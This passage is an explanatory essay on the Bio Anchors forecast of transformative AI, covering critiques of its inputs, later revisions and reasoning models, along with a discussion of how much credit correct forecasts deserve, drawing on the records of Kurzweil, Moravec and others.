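The 2.5% is a guess; Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and admitted the figure was hard to base on data. His best evidence came from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. It found that leading models of late 2024 scored about as well on a set of AI research problems as human experts who had about four hours. Success on short, well-defined problems is only a rough guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can take over.

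An error in that guess would matter less than an error in the remaining gap. If the 2024 systems could automate only 1% of research tasks, a gap of six orders of magnitude gives a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, five times Crox's figure. If the gap is also eight orders instead of six, the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson based the gap on seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size. Biology therefore still influences the date, though Crox relied on it much less than Cotra did.

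Nobody could have made this correction in 2020, because it depends on seeing what later systems could do. A better estimate for methods, however, might have been possible at the time.

### What the brain figure measured

Cotra multiplied her estimate for the brain by ten, relying partly on comparisons between human inventions and the products of evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes an objection from David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the 2026 article. He says Cotra's reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves. He argues that most of her reference points had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

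This is a serious problem for an estimate meant to describe one particular year's methods. Researchers making the same comparisons in 2000 would also have concluded that their algorithms were slightly less efficient than a brain, even though none of those algorithms could have learned to hold a conversation. Schneider-Joseph quotes a figure of 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, while Cotra's report settled on one order of magnitude, but his objection applies to either figure.

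Cotra also had evidence that depended more on current methods. She compared AI systems with animals whose brains seemed to perform a similar amount of computation. For example, she judged that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and was about as impressive as a honeybee. In his 2022 review, Alexander said he had no idea what that meant, since bees don't play computer games.

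An error in the brain figure causes a larger error in the compute requirement. In Cotra's model, a tenfold increase in operations per second also means ten times as many parameters. If the number of training examples rises in proportion, training compute rises a hundredfold. That would add about three and a half years to the wait if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or about two years if it grows 10.7-fold.

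Horizon length is no easier to check. Cotra's horizon is how long a model in training must act before it can learn how well it did, while METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. A model trained mainly to predict the next word may go on to complete a task that takes a person several hours. Alexander argues that METR's measurements rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is not yet transformative. But those abilities don't rule out short horizons in Cotra's sense, and may even suggest that short-horizon training achieves more than she expected.

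### Warnings about sensitivity

The blogger nostalgebraist was one of two critics who had warned about the inputs. He argued that the result of Cotra's complicated model depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any amount that AI might require. He added, almost as an aside, that her forecast of how methods would improve relied on one paper about image recognition, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist's main complaint was mistaken, because AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails, but that he identified the most important input in his aside.

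Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that methods would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also said her model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for how fast prices fell and how fast methods improved.

If Cotra had considered yearly gains from methods of 1.3-fold, 2-fold and 3-fold equally likely, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about twenty-two, sixteen and thirteen years to close, using Alexander's figures for everything else. Nearly all the width of her published range of dates came from uncertainty about the compute requirement. The model put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at only about 8%, partly because it ruled out much faster progress in methods.

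Cotra provided a spreadsheet in which readers could change her assumptions. Karnofsky considered her forecast the most informative available, but thought its many uncertain estimates made it less reliable. People using her framework or similar models have obtained median dates up to sixty years apart.

| Source of the inputs | Main change | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | None | 2052 |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | His own values for the inputs | About 2030 |
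| Alexander, 2022 | Different weights, smaller budgets, slower price falls, faster methods | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Slower growth in budgets, slower price falls, faster methods | About 2090 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, 2023 | Newer trends and a requirement based on scaling laws | 2036 |

The Direct Approach estimates the training compute needed for transformative AI by extrapolating scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to its performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the Direct Approach model's default settings gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050, although Epoch AI did not present those settings as its staff's overall view.

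The superforecasters' inputs gave a later date for transformative AI, and Hadshar identifies slow growth in spending as the biggest reason. The superforecasters expected the largest budget to double only every 8.4 years. This outweighed their expectation that better methods would halve the compute needed for image recognition every 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra's rate for transformative AI. They didn't endorse the model, which gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs. When asked directly, they put the chance below 4%.

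Kokotajlo replaced Cotra's inputs with values he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. The model is very sensitive to the compute requirement. Hadshar notes that even the slow growth superforecasters predicted is consistent with AI arriving very soon if the requirement is low enough.

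## Whether a right model with a wrong date counts as a success

Alexander and his critics agree that Cotra's median of 2052 was too late. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander still treats the history of Bio Anchors as good news for forecasting, because correcting one or two inputs produces a date that would have looked prescient in 2020. His critics answer that anyone can get a good date from a model after learning which numbers to change, and that Yudkowsky came closer without building a model.

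Nobody knows the true date yet, so both sides are comparing Cotra's forecast with current opinion. Alexander thinks current opinion favours dates before 2050, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median of 2050, assuming that AI arrives this century. If those experts are right, Cotra's date was excellent and she didn't make the error that Alexander explains.

### What survived of the model

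Alexander credits Cotra with three claims that he found unintuitive at first: that AI has improved since 2020 because companies built giant data centres, that better methods have multiplied the effect of compute, and that progress has been smooth enough to measure. He finds only two sharp changes in the trend. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew when she wrote, and the length of tasks AI can complete began to rise faster around 2024.

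Larger models could have stopped improving, or somebody could have invented a method so different that earlier measurements of progress no longer applied. Cotra deserves credit for betting against both. Her multiplier has held up less well, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the training run and on the older method it is compared with.

Alexander also says that with correct inputs the model would have given roughly the dates people expect today. This is a weak test, because dividing a gap by a growth rate can give almost any date, depending on the inputs. If opinion had settled on 2090 instead, the model would have matched it with the superforecasters' inputs.

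Later forecasters kept Cotra's basic calculation but dropped most of her comparisons to biology. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, still estimates how much effective compute AI will need. It bases that estimate on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Critics find it odd to credit Cotra for forecasts that replaced her compute requirement, which was the hardest quantity to estimate.

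Kokotajlo got a median of about 2030 by changing Cotra's inputs. When someone later suggested that he must have picked the inputs to match a date he already had in mind, he answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round. If he remembers correctly, the framework helped at least one forecaster, although Cotra's own inputs would have misled him.

### Judging by the result

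Some of Alexander's critics think a forecast should get credit only for valid reasoning and an accurate result, not for effort or the terms it introduced. In their view, Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, and there is little more to discuss.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, his character allows that Moravec's flawed argument could still lead to the right year, so a correct date doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. By the same standard, an accurate guess that AI would come before 2050 doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky's reasoning.

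*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also proposes a test that can be applied before the forecast date arrives. Yudkowsky tells Open Philanthropy that if its model is solid enough to produce a year like 2050, it should also produce "nearer-term bold predictions." The character representing the foundation replies that a wide range of dates doesn't require such predictions. But Cotra had made some, about budgets, hardware prices and methods, and only the one about methods was badly wrong. Her record on these inputs is respectable, although none of the predictions tested her estimate of what AI requires.

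The date matters more to people who think Open Philanthropy acted on it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, from December 2025, Yudkowsky said he believed that the foundation's position in 2020 centred on Cotra's thirty-year median, and that poorly founded views like this one controlled funding and crowded out saner ones. He asked readers to correct him if he had the history wrong.

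A commenter with some inside knowledge wrote under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that a thirty-year median was a fair summary but left out a great deal. Another Open Philanthropy report had given much later dates, and Davidson's model gave much earlier ones. The commenter also didn't think Open Philanthropy had set out to promote any of them. Karnofsky had written in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he saw the report as a tool for informing views about timing, not as a complete forecast.

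Defenders of the foundation add that it spent heavily on the possibility that AI would arrive within two decades, when nearly everyone else thought it was far off. That decision depended on the chance of an early arrival rather than the median date. But Cotra's model put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at only about 8%, so someone who relied on it would have taken that possibility seriously but still prepared too little.

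### Whether extreme anchors cancel out

Critics also object to how Cotra reached her median. Her evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, and few people think AI developers will need anything like it. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors "cancel out," so removing them barely changes the estimates.

Averaging does reduce error when people estimate the same quantity and make independent mistakes. If there are n estimates, each with a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has a typical error of

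σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging six independent estimates reduces the error to 0.41σ, but if the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 0.91σ, because most of each error is common to all six.

Five of Cotra's six anchors use the same estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. If that estimate is ten times too low, all five computing requirements are too low as well, and averaging them cannot correct the error.

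The anchors are also competing answers rather than repeated measurements of the same quantity. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AI needs either 10²⁸ operations (Cotra's adjusted figure for a lifetime) or 10⁴¹ (her figure for evolution). Averaging the exponents gives about 3 × 10³⁴, which the forecaster is certain is wrong. That figure is also Cotra's median for the medium-horizon network.

Cotra gave each anchor a range of possible requirements, combined the ranges according to their weights, and found the date by which AI was as likely as not to have arrived. This was more sensible than averaging the exponents, because an extreme anchor pulls the median up or down by an amount that depends little on how extreme it is. If she had put the evolution anchor at 10⁶⁰ instead of 10⁴¹, her median would hardly have moved.

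Her weights happened to balance. According to Alexander's 2022 review, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together get 35% of the weight. The long-horizon and evolution anchors, plus the chance that every anchor is too low, also get 35%. The medium-horizon network, in the middle, gets the remaining 30%. Alexander is right that the extremes cancel, but that shows only that the weights were roughly symmetrical around the middle figure, which is no reason to believe it.

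One critic compared Cotra to an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% but gets the bottom of her range from the Second Coming and the top from the arrival of aliens. Even if the two extremes cancel out, the critic argued, an economist who takes such scenarios seriously may have gone wrong elsewhere too. This is a fair reason to check the middle anchor, but it can't replace the check, because Cotra's count of worms has no bearing on how she estimated the training needs of a brain-sized network.

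The choice of horizon matters more than Alexander claims in his second argument. He says it makes little difference when AI has to cross twelve orders of magnitude, but Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon networks differ by seven. At the growth rate he attributes to her, covering that gap takes nearly thirteen years, more than the ten years he gains by correcting the rate. Even at the faster, corrected rate, it takes about seven years.

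A combined forecast can still express ignorance honestly if its range is wide enough. Cotra's range was wide enough for the computing requirement but not for growth.

### The authority of a long report

In 2021, Yudkowsky worried that a huge, careful report with many alternative calculations would lead readers to give its conclusion more authority than it deserved. He thought that listing the ways the report might be wrong wouldn't help unless the list ended with a decision to throw the model out and start again.

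A commenter in the 2026 dispute made the same complaint by adapting an old joke about an engineer's bill, with $5 charged for ordering a 169-page report and $495 for having it reach the right conclusion. The commenter thought many readers still found the report more impressive than Yudkowsky's dialogue, even though they believed the dialogue had turned out better.

There is some evidence that the report's length didn't lead readers to scrutinize the part that most needed it. In an Astral Codex Ten open thread, Alexander passed on Schneider-Joseph's objection to Cotra's comparisons between human inventions and biology. He said he had never heard the point and asked people who knew the report better whether everyone had missed it. One person who had found Bio Anchors useful conceded that this part of the argument depended on an eight-page document with fragile support. He would have liked someone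 to repeat the comparisons with the technology of 1950 and 2000, to see whether the gap between artificial and natural designs stays constant across fields.

Another commenter avoided the problem by refusing to publish a figure. In 2015 he had to estimate the future market for carbon fibre in cars, and reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He gave his employers a chart of how the market might develop and what to do in each case. Cotra's requirement was far more uncertain than the size of that market, but a thousandfold error in it changes the date by about five years at her growth rate, while an error that large makes a market estimate useless.

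The remaining disagreement is over how much to learn from an argument that is weak but better than the alternatives. Its defenders point out that people in 2020 had only vague opinions about AI timing, so even a shaky argument with some connection to the facts could reasonably change their minds a lot. They also had to make decisions, and doing nothing was one of the options. Sceptics answer that if AI were coming in a very different year, somebody would have produced an equally shaky argument for that year, so working out one unlikely story in detail should change a forecast very little.

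Cotra was cautious about the report's authority, calling it a draft and asking people not to circulate its main results without the surrounding explanation. Her openness about the inputs made the later corrections possible. Crox could compare her colleague's growth rates with new data because they were written down as separate numbers rather than left as an intuition.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

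When Cotra moved her median to 2040, she attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations rather than to events. For example, she had lowered her bar for transformative AI and thought it more likely that training with quick feedback would be enough. She made this change before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so she wasn't reacting to the excitement that followed.

If Cotra could move her median ten years earlier without much new evidence, a forecaster with the facts of 2020 could have defended either 2040 or 2050. This complicates Alexander's claim that one bad input spoiled the forecast. The choice of target and training method also mattered. Alexander guesses that her median is now even earlier.

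### Yudkowsky's own predictions

Yudkowsky made several predictions in the dialogue that can now be compared with events. The clearest was his guess that a brain-sized GPT would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better." GPT-4 didn't exist yet, so he was using the name for whatever came next.

Nobody is known to have trained a network with the 300 trillion parameters Cotra's calculation called for, so the exact prediction remains untested. But he expected the model's prediction error to level off early, and it hasn't over the range developers have tried. Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held. The leading systems are still neural networks descended from the GPT design, and they can do far more than GPT-4.

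Yudkowsky can reply that developers didn't reach this point just by making GPT larger. They also added new kinds of training, which produced much of the improvement since 2024. The guess was wrong about the error levelling off, but it may have been partly right that the original training method wouldn't be enough.

In his guess about GPT, he underrated what a simple design could do with more compute, and he had made a similar mistake before. In the same dialogue he recalls arguing with Robin Hanson that AI designs would work across many fields without much adjustment for each. AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 then went further in that direction than he had expected.

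Yudkowsky also said it was not his "mainline prediction" that mixture of experts would succeed. The technique has since become a standard part of large language models. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them at a time.

The miss is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's general argument. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the technique halves the compute required only once, and Cotra's model already assumed repeated halvings. Yudkowsky also chose the example because he thought it would fail. He said he wouldn't have drawn attention to a method he considered promising, because he didn't want to speed up AI. That choice was principled, but it meant withholding the predictions that would have best tested his judgment.

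His broadest prediction was that developers would find a way to build AI with less computing power than Cotra had calculated. Alexander reads this as an argument that either deep learning succeeds quickly or somebody invents something better before 2050, and that Cotra's date is too late in both cases. Alexander thinks deep learning has succeeded quickly and that the argument was "basically on the mark."

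The logic is sound, and Karnofsky used it to defend Cotra when he said that her route set a latest date. But it doesn't show how much earlier AI should come, and Yudkowsky wouldn't name a year. He also seems to have expected the wrong alternative, since he doubted that the GPT design could produce such AI. Current opinion is that he was right that Cotra's date was too late, but mostly wrong about why.

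### Whether reasoning models were a new method

The best candidate for the kind of change Yudkowsky expected is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in 2024. Reasoning models give better answers when they take more steps, so developers can improve results by using more compute both in training and when the model is used.

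Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, GPT-4.5 took more than 10²⁶, and GPT-5 probably took only about 5 × 10²⁵, although it came out after GPT-4.5 and was much more capable. If OpenAI's main models had followed the 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute that Alexander uses, GPT-5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶, or eight or nine times as much.

AI ability kept growing quickly even as growth in training compute slowed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that GPT-4 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. For GPT-5, the figure was about three and a half hours, or somewhat less after a later correction. Task length therefore grew about sixtyfold while training compute grew two and a half times.

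Critics of Alexander take this as a change in how ability grows with compute, the relation Cotra relied on. Her formula has a term for the operations a model performs in each second of activity, but none for how long the finished model spends on a problem. Two systems trained with the same compute would come out equally capable in her calculation, even if one thought for a second and the other for an hour.

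Alexander accepts that the 2024 bend is real, but he doesn't think it is the sort of break Yudkowsky had in mind. It appeared in a quantity that Cotra wasn't forecasting, and he suspects it was too small to show on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Others defend Cotra by arguing that longer thinking gave developers perhaps two years of progress at almost no cost, but soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person. They add that the new training uses compute much less efficiently than training to predict text, and that its early gains were large partly because developers had spent so little on it before.

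Yudkowsky set a lower standard than Alexander does for overturning Cotra's calculation. He wrote that even a small change within deep learning would overturn it if the change more than halved the computing power needed for training every two years. Reasoning models probably meet that standard. But ordinary progress in methods also met it, if such progress really cut the computing power needed to a third each year, and a forecaster could allow for that by changing one number.

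Reasoning models are harder to account for in this way. Assuming faster progress in methods would capture the saving in training compute, but it would miss the compute used to run the model, which now depends on the length of its reasoning. A forecaster keeping Cotra's approach would have to estimate the compute for training, the compute for running the model, and how far one can replace the other. Counting only training compute is therefore a defect in the forecasting model, although correcting it is a much smaller change than the move from hand-written rules to neural networks.

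## How much credit a correct prediction deserves

When many people forecast the same event, a few will be right by chance, and afterwards they look just like people who understood something. A correct forecast deserves more credit the more plausible its method was beforehand and the fewer other methods people were trying.

### Twenty methods and one hit

Suppose that twenty forecasters each use a different method to date human-level AI. The numbers in this example are invented. A worthless method has a 10% chance of giving roughly the right date. A valid method has a 40% chance, because even a good method can fail if someone feeds it bad inputs. If all twenty methods are worthless, the chance that at least one of them hits is

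1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If one of the twenty methods is valid, the chance that somebody gets the date right is about 92%. An observer who learns only that somebody got the date right therefore learns almost nothing about whether any of the methods works.

Now suppose the observer had picked out one method in advance and given it a 20% chance of being valid. If it hits, the chance that it is valid becomes

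(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%

Another observer thought there was a 20% chance that one of the twenty methods was valid but had no idea which, so she gave each 1%. If only one method predicted correctly, its chance of being valid would rise to only about 4%.

The correct prediction is equally strong evidence for both observers, since it multiplies each one's odds by about four. Their conclusions differ because their starting probabilities did. In hindsight, the successful method can seem to have been the obvious one to watch, so people may give it the 20% starting probability when they would really have given it the 1%.

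Paul the octopus picked the winners of eight matches at the 2010 football World Cup, which someone tossing a coin would do about once in 256 attempts. Getting one AI date right by luck is much more likely than that, yet few people concluded that Paul understood football. Forecasts from computing power are more plausible to begin with, because they come with an argument. A reader who agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody knows how much compute AI requires will still start with low odds that the method works, and one who agrees with Shulman that compute drives progress will start with higher odds. A correct date should multiply both readers' odds by the same amount, so it won't end their disagreement.

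### Who else was forecasting

The real number of competing forecasts is larger than twenty. The cleaned-up AI Impacts collection has 65, about half of which gave a date of 2037 or earlier. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, several of those forecasters will probably be within a few years of the truth, whatever they based their dates on.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did not all become well known in the same way. Kurzweil's boldness made him famous long before anyone could check his date for AI, so people don't cite him only because his forecast now looks good. Legg is prominent because he co-founded DeepMind. A person who expects AI in his lifetime is more likely to start an AI company, and if the company succeeds, more people hear about his forecast. Legg's success may also have helped to bring AI sooner, in which case, if AI arrived in 2028 as he predicted, that would be partly a result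 of DeepMind's work.

By contrast, the person who added up the computation done by evolution has gone uncredited. Yudkowsky remembers the argument from about 2006 but calls its author "Somebody". If AI were still nowhere in sight in 2100, historians would be trying to identify that person.

People do remember some failed forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped to make significant progress on machine intelligence in one summer. Forecasts that were neither very good nor memorably bad are the most likely to be forgotten, and a reader would need them to count how many people were making forecasts.

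Three correct forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem if the forecasters relied on the same facts. In the invented example, three independent hits by one method would multiply the odds that it is valid by 64, raising the probability from 20% to 94%. If all three forecasters had taken their dates from the same graph, their forecasts would count as one hit, and the probability would rise only to 50%.

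Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the same history of computer hardware, and Legg formed his view after reading Kurzweil. If chips had stopped improving in 1995, all three would have been wrong for the same reason. They also made some separate judgments, so their three dates are somewhat stronger evidence than one forecast, but much weaker than three independent ones.

### Bold forecasts that come true

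In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang argued that an accurate forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a person who takes all the available information into account seldom predicts one. People who overreact to signals are more likely to predict them, as Fang explained in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Denrell and Fang derived their claim from a formal model, and the results of two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters were consistent with it.

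Suppose five of the next hundred economic reports will contain a shock. A careful forecaster predicts two shocks and is right once, while a rash one predicts thirty and is right three times. Anyone who counts only correctly predicted shocks will favor the rash forecaster, three to one, and overlook his twenty-seven false alarms.

The Wall Street Journal regularly asked about fifty economists for predictions. Denrell and Fang used the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and called an outcome extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most successes had six. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*).

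One winner in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, had raised his inflation forecast after visiting a company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Keohane adds the better-known case of Nouriel Roubini, who warned in 2006 of a housing crash and a nasty recession. In 2009 Roubini expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115.

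People can make the same mistake by choosing which cases to score, even if they favour nobody's personality. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues showed this with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a larger random part. One simulated forecaster used everything knowable, another always gave the long-run average, and a third added 2.5 to the first one's forecast.

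| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses everything knowable | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always gives the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Adds 2.5 to the best forecast | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The third forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best in the cases people talk about. Lerch and colleagues observe that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." Specialists still make this mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points to recent studies that scored weather models only when extreme weather occurred, and so never penalised false alarms.

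People are asking who predicted AI's rapid progress because that progress happened, and if AI had stalled, they would be asking who had doubted the hype. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. For AI, that means looking at everyone who ever said it was about twenty years away, including Herbert Simon in 1965, not just those who said so around 2010.

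Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, review several models in which the biggest winners are not the most able. In one, firms compete for first place, and as the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most erratic results, whatever its average. Hundreds of people have tried to name the right year for AI, so that contest probably favours wild guessers too. But Liu and Tsay also say that copying the most successful can be sensible, because they may be both luckier and better than everyone else. In some of their other examples, early luck brings further success, as when a song spreads because it is already popular. Popularity can also bring a forecast more readers, but it does little to make the forecast's date correct.

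The results for the economists may apply only partly to Moravec. The economists made short-range predictions of a few well-known quantities, and the average forecast they departed from was fairly accurate. AI researchers who thought intelligent machines were centuries away had no such record, so disagreeing with them was not a sign of overreacting. Denrell also exempts the statistician Nate Silver, who called all fifty states correctly in the 2012 American presidential election, because Silver's forecasts were much like other people's but more precise. Moravec's hardware forecast resembles Silver's because it extended a trend that others had measured, but his date for AI was much bolder.

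### Whole records

A correct prediction is best judged alongside everything else the forecaster predicted. Moravec expected machines to match people perhaps in the 1980s, then by about 2040, then by 2053. If AI arrives in the late 2030s, an admirer can quote the second date and a critic the first. Somebody who makes two unrelated guesses, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 19% chance that at least one will be right. Moravec had reasons for his revisions, so this overstates the problem, but his best date still deserves less credit than if it were his only one. Of his predictions whose dates have passed, those about hardware came true early, but those about what machines would do were mostly too optimistic.

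Kurzweil has a longer record. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who also helped collect the dated AI forecasts, was not satisfied with the ratings he could find. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he picked ten of the predictions at random and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers, who also divided the predictions about evenly between true and false.

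Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements that Kurzweil had made twenty years earlier. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about the rest. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These five were about virtual presence, such as three-dimensional phone calls and artificial touch. One of the statements they rated most accurate was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about databases recording their every move.

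Kurzweil could have given himself 86% without being dishonest, because many of the statements are vague and he could settle each doubtful case in his own favour. On a five-point scale, the volunteers' ratings of a typical statement varied by about one point.

Two of the predictions judged false, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, became true in 2020, so an assessor who started a year later would have counted them as successes. A reader of the assessment pointed out that the cause was a pandemic, not the advances in technology that Kurzweil had in mind.

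In the same reader discussion, one person gave a 15% chance that Kurzweil is basically right but ten years early, and a 25% chance that he is basically right but expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. The first correction would move his 1999 forecast of human-level AI from 2029 to 2039, and the second would move it to 2059. Armstrong doubted that any consistent rule would correct Kurzweil's dates. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve some credit, but much less than somebody whose other twenty-year forecasts had mostly come true.

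Choosing Moravec and Kurzweil already favours people with famous successes. The economist Tyler Cowen had warned against this kind of selection, and Karnofsky tried to avoid it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked Arb Research to score the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for their stories. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction. The table shows the share of correct predictions among those made at least thirty years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones.

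| Writer | All predictions | Purely about technology | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky considers the overall record respectable for people who put little effort into forecasting, though he accepts that there is no standard for how many such predictions an ordinary thoughtful person would get right.

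These percentages measure how well people predicted whether something would happen, more than how well they predicted when it would happen, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb filled in an average one. The most relevant predictions are difficult ones about technology with a definite date. Only eighteen of those turned out clearly right or wrong. Eleven were right, but eighteen cases are too few to support a general rule.

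Studies of professional forecasts give similarly mixed results. Karnofsky reports that about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, proved accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had claimed to be 90% to 95% sure, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky judges accuracy separately from confidence, since a forecaster who is right 45% of the time about surprising developments is useful to anyone who ignores how sure he sounds. Two other studies found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, which are hard to compare without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

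In a less favourable review, another reviewer started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one he examined had a poor record. To learn which methods work, he had to add forecasters he remembered as good, which he acknowledged could bias the comparison. His results differ from Karnofsky's partly because the two reviewers chose different people and graded them by different standards.

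Neither review separately scores forecasts calculated from measured trends, so the best evidence for quantitative methods is still the backtests of technology costs by Nagy, Farmer and their colleagues. Those backtests don't test whether people can convert a price into a date for an invention, which Yudkowsky thinks they almost never manage. He notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that people foresaw both nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, but not when they would arrive. Some predicted them decades too early, and others said two years beforehand that they were fifty years away.

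### Hits along the way

A forecaster can earn more credit by predicting the steps as well as the result. Suppose a theory makes three unrelated claims about what will happen on the way to AI. A worthless theory has a 30% chance of being right about each, and a valid one has an 80% chance. The chance of getting all three right is

0.3³ ≈ 3% for the worthless theory

0.8³ ≈ 51% for the valid one

Three correct predictions multiply the odds that a theory is valid by about nineteen. A theory that started with a 1% chance of being valid rises to 16%, and one that started at 20% rises to 83%. The single correct date in the first example raised those chances to only 4% and 50%. Luck is a much worse explanation for a series of successes than for one, provided that the forecaster made the predictions in advance and that one success does not guarantee the next. Two forecasts of the price of computing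 read from the same trend line, for example, are closer to one prediction than two.

The steps also have to test the part of the theory that people doubt. Moravec's correct hardware forecast doesn't, since Yudkowsky accepts it and still rejects the date for AI. Legg's early bet on learning methods that could use more data and computation counts for more, because it was about how hardware would turn into ability, and it has held up.

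Misses count against a theory. On the same invented figures, a valid theory misses a step 20% of the time and a worthless one 70% of the time, so one miss slightly more than cancels one hit. Moravec wrongly expected animal skills to come before human reasoning. That belief was not essential to his forecast, but his defenders can't count only the steps he got right.

Karnofsky made a related argument in his reply to Yudkowsky. He thought that if AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's forecast will look good enough that anyone unsure whether its reasoning was valid or just noise should become noticeably more confident that it was valid. He is right that confidence should rise. In the first example, even the observer with no favourite should quadruple her confidence in the successful method.

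How much a correct forecast should raise confidence in the method behind it depends on how close the forecast had to be to count as correct. A year picked at random from the next hundred has about a 10% chance of falling within five years of the truth, and up to a 40% chance of falling within twenty. So even if a method always came within twenty years, one such success would multiply the odds favoring it over random guessing by only two and a half. Karnofsky was willing to be impressed by a forecast that was off by forty years, a standard that almost any guess within a single century would meet. That standard still distinguishes Moravec from colleagues who expected to wait several centuries.

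### The critics' dates

Yudkowsky now benefits from hindsight in the same way. His readers remember that he thought Cotra's median of 2050 was too late, which is now the majority view. But he named no year, and "well before 2050" covers more than two decades. It was also a common view among people who had published a date for AI, so someone could easily have held it for bad reasons and still look right today.

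His full record is less favorable to him than the dialogue is. His early hope for 2005 and his forecast of 2020 both failed. He has since explained why he thinks nobody can know the year, and he says good timing almost never comes from knowledge, which makes it awkward for his admirers to praise his.

Other critics are now rarely mentioned. In 2022 superforecasters thought transformative AI very unlikely by 2070. If making models larger had stopped improving them that year, people would now be quoting the superforecasters for having recognized the flaws in Bio Anchors, and Yudkowsky's complaint that 2050 was too late would look like one more premature prediction.

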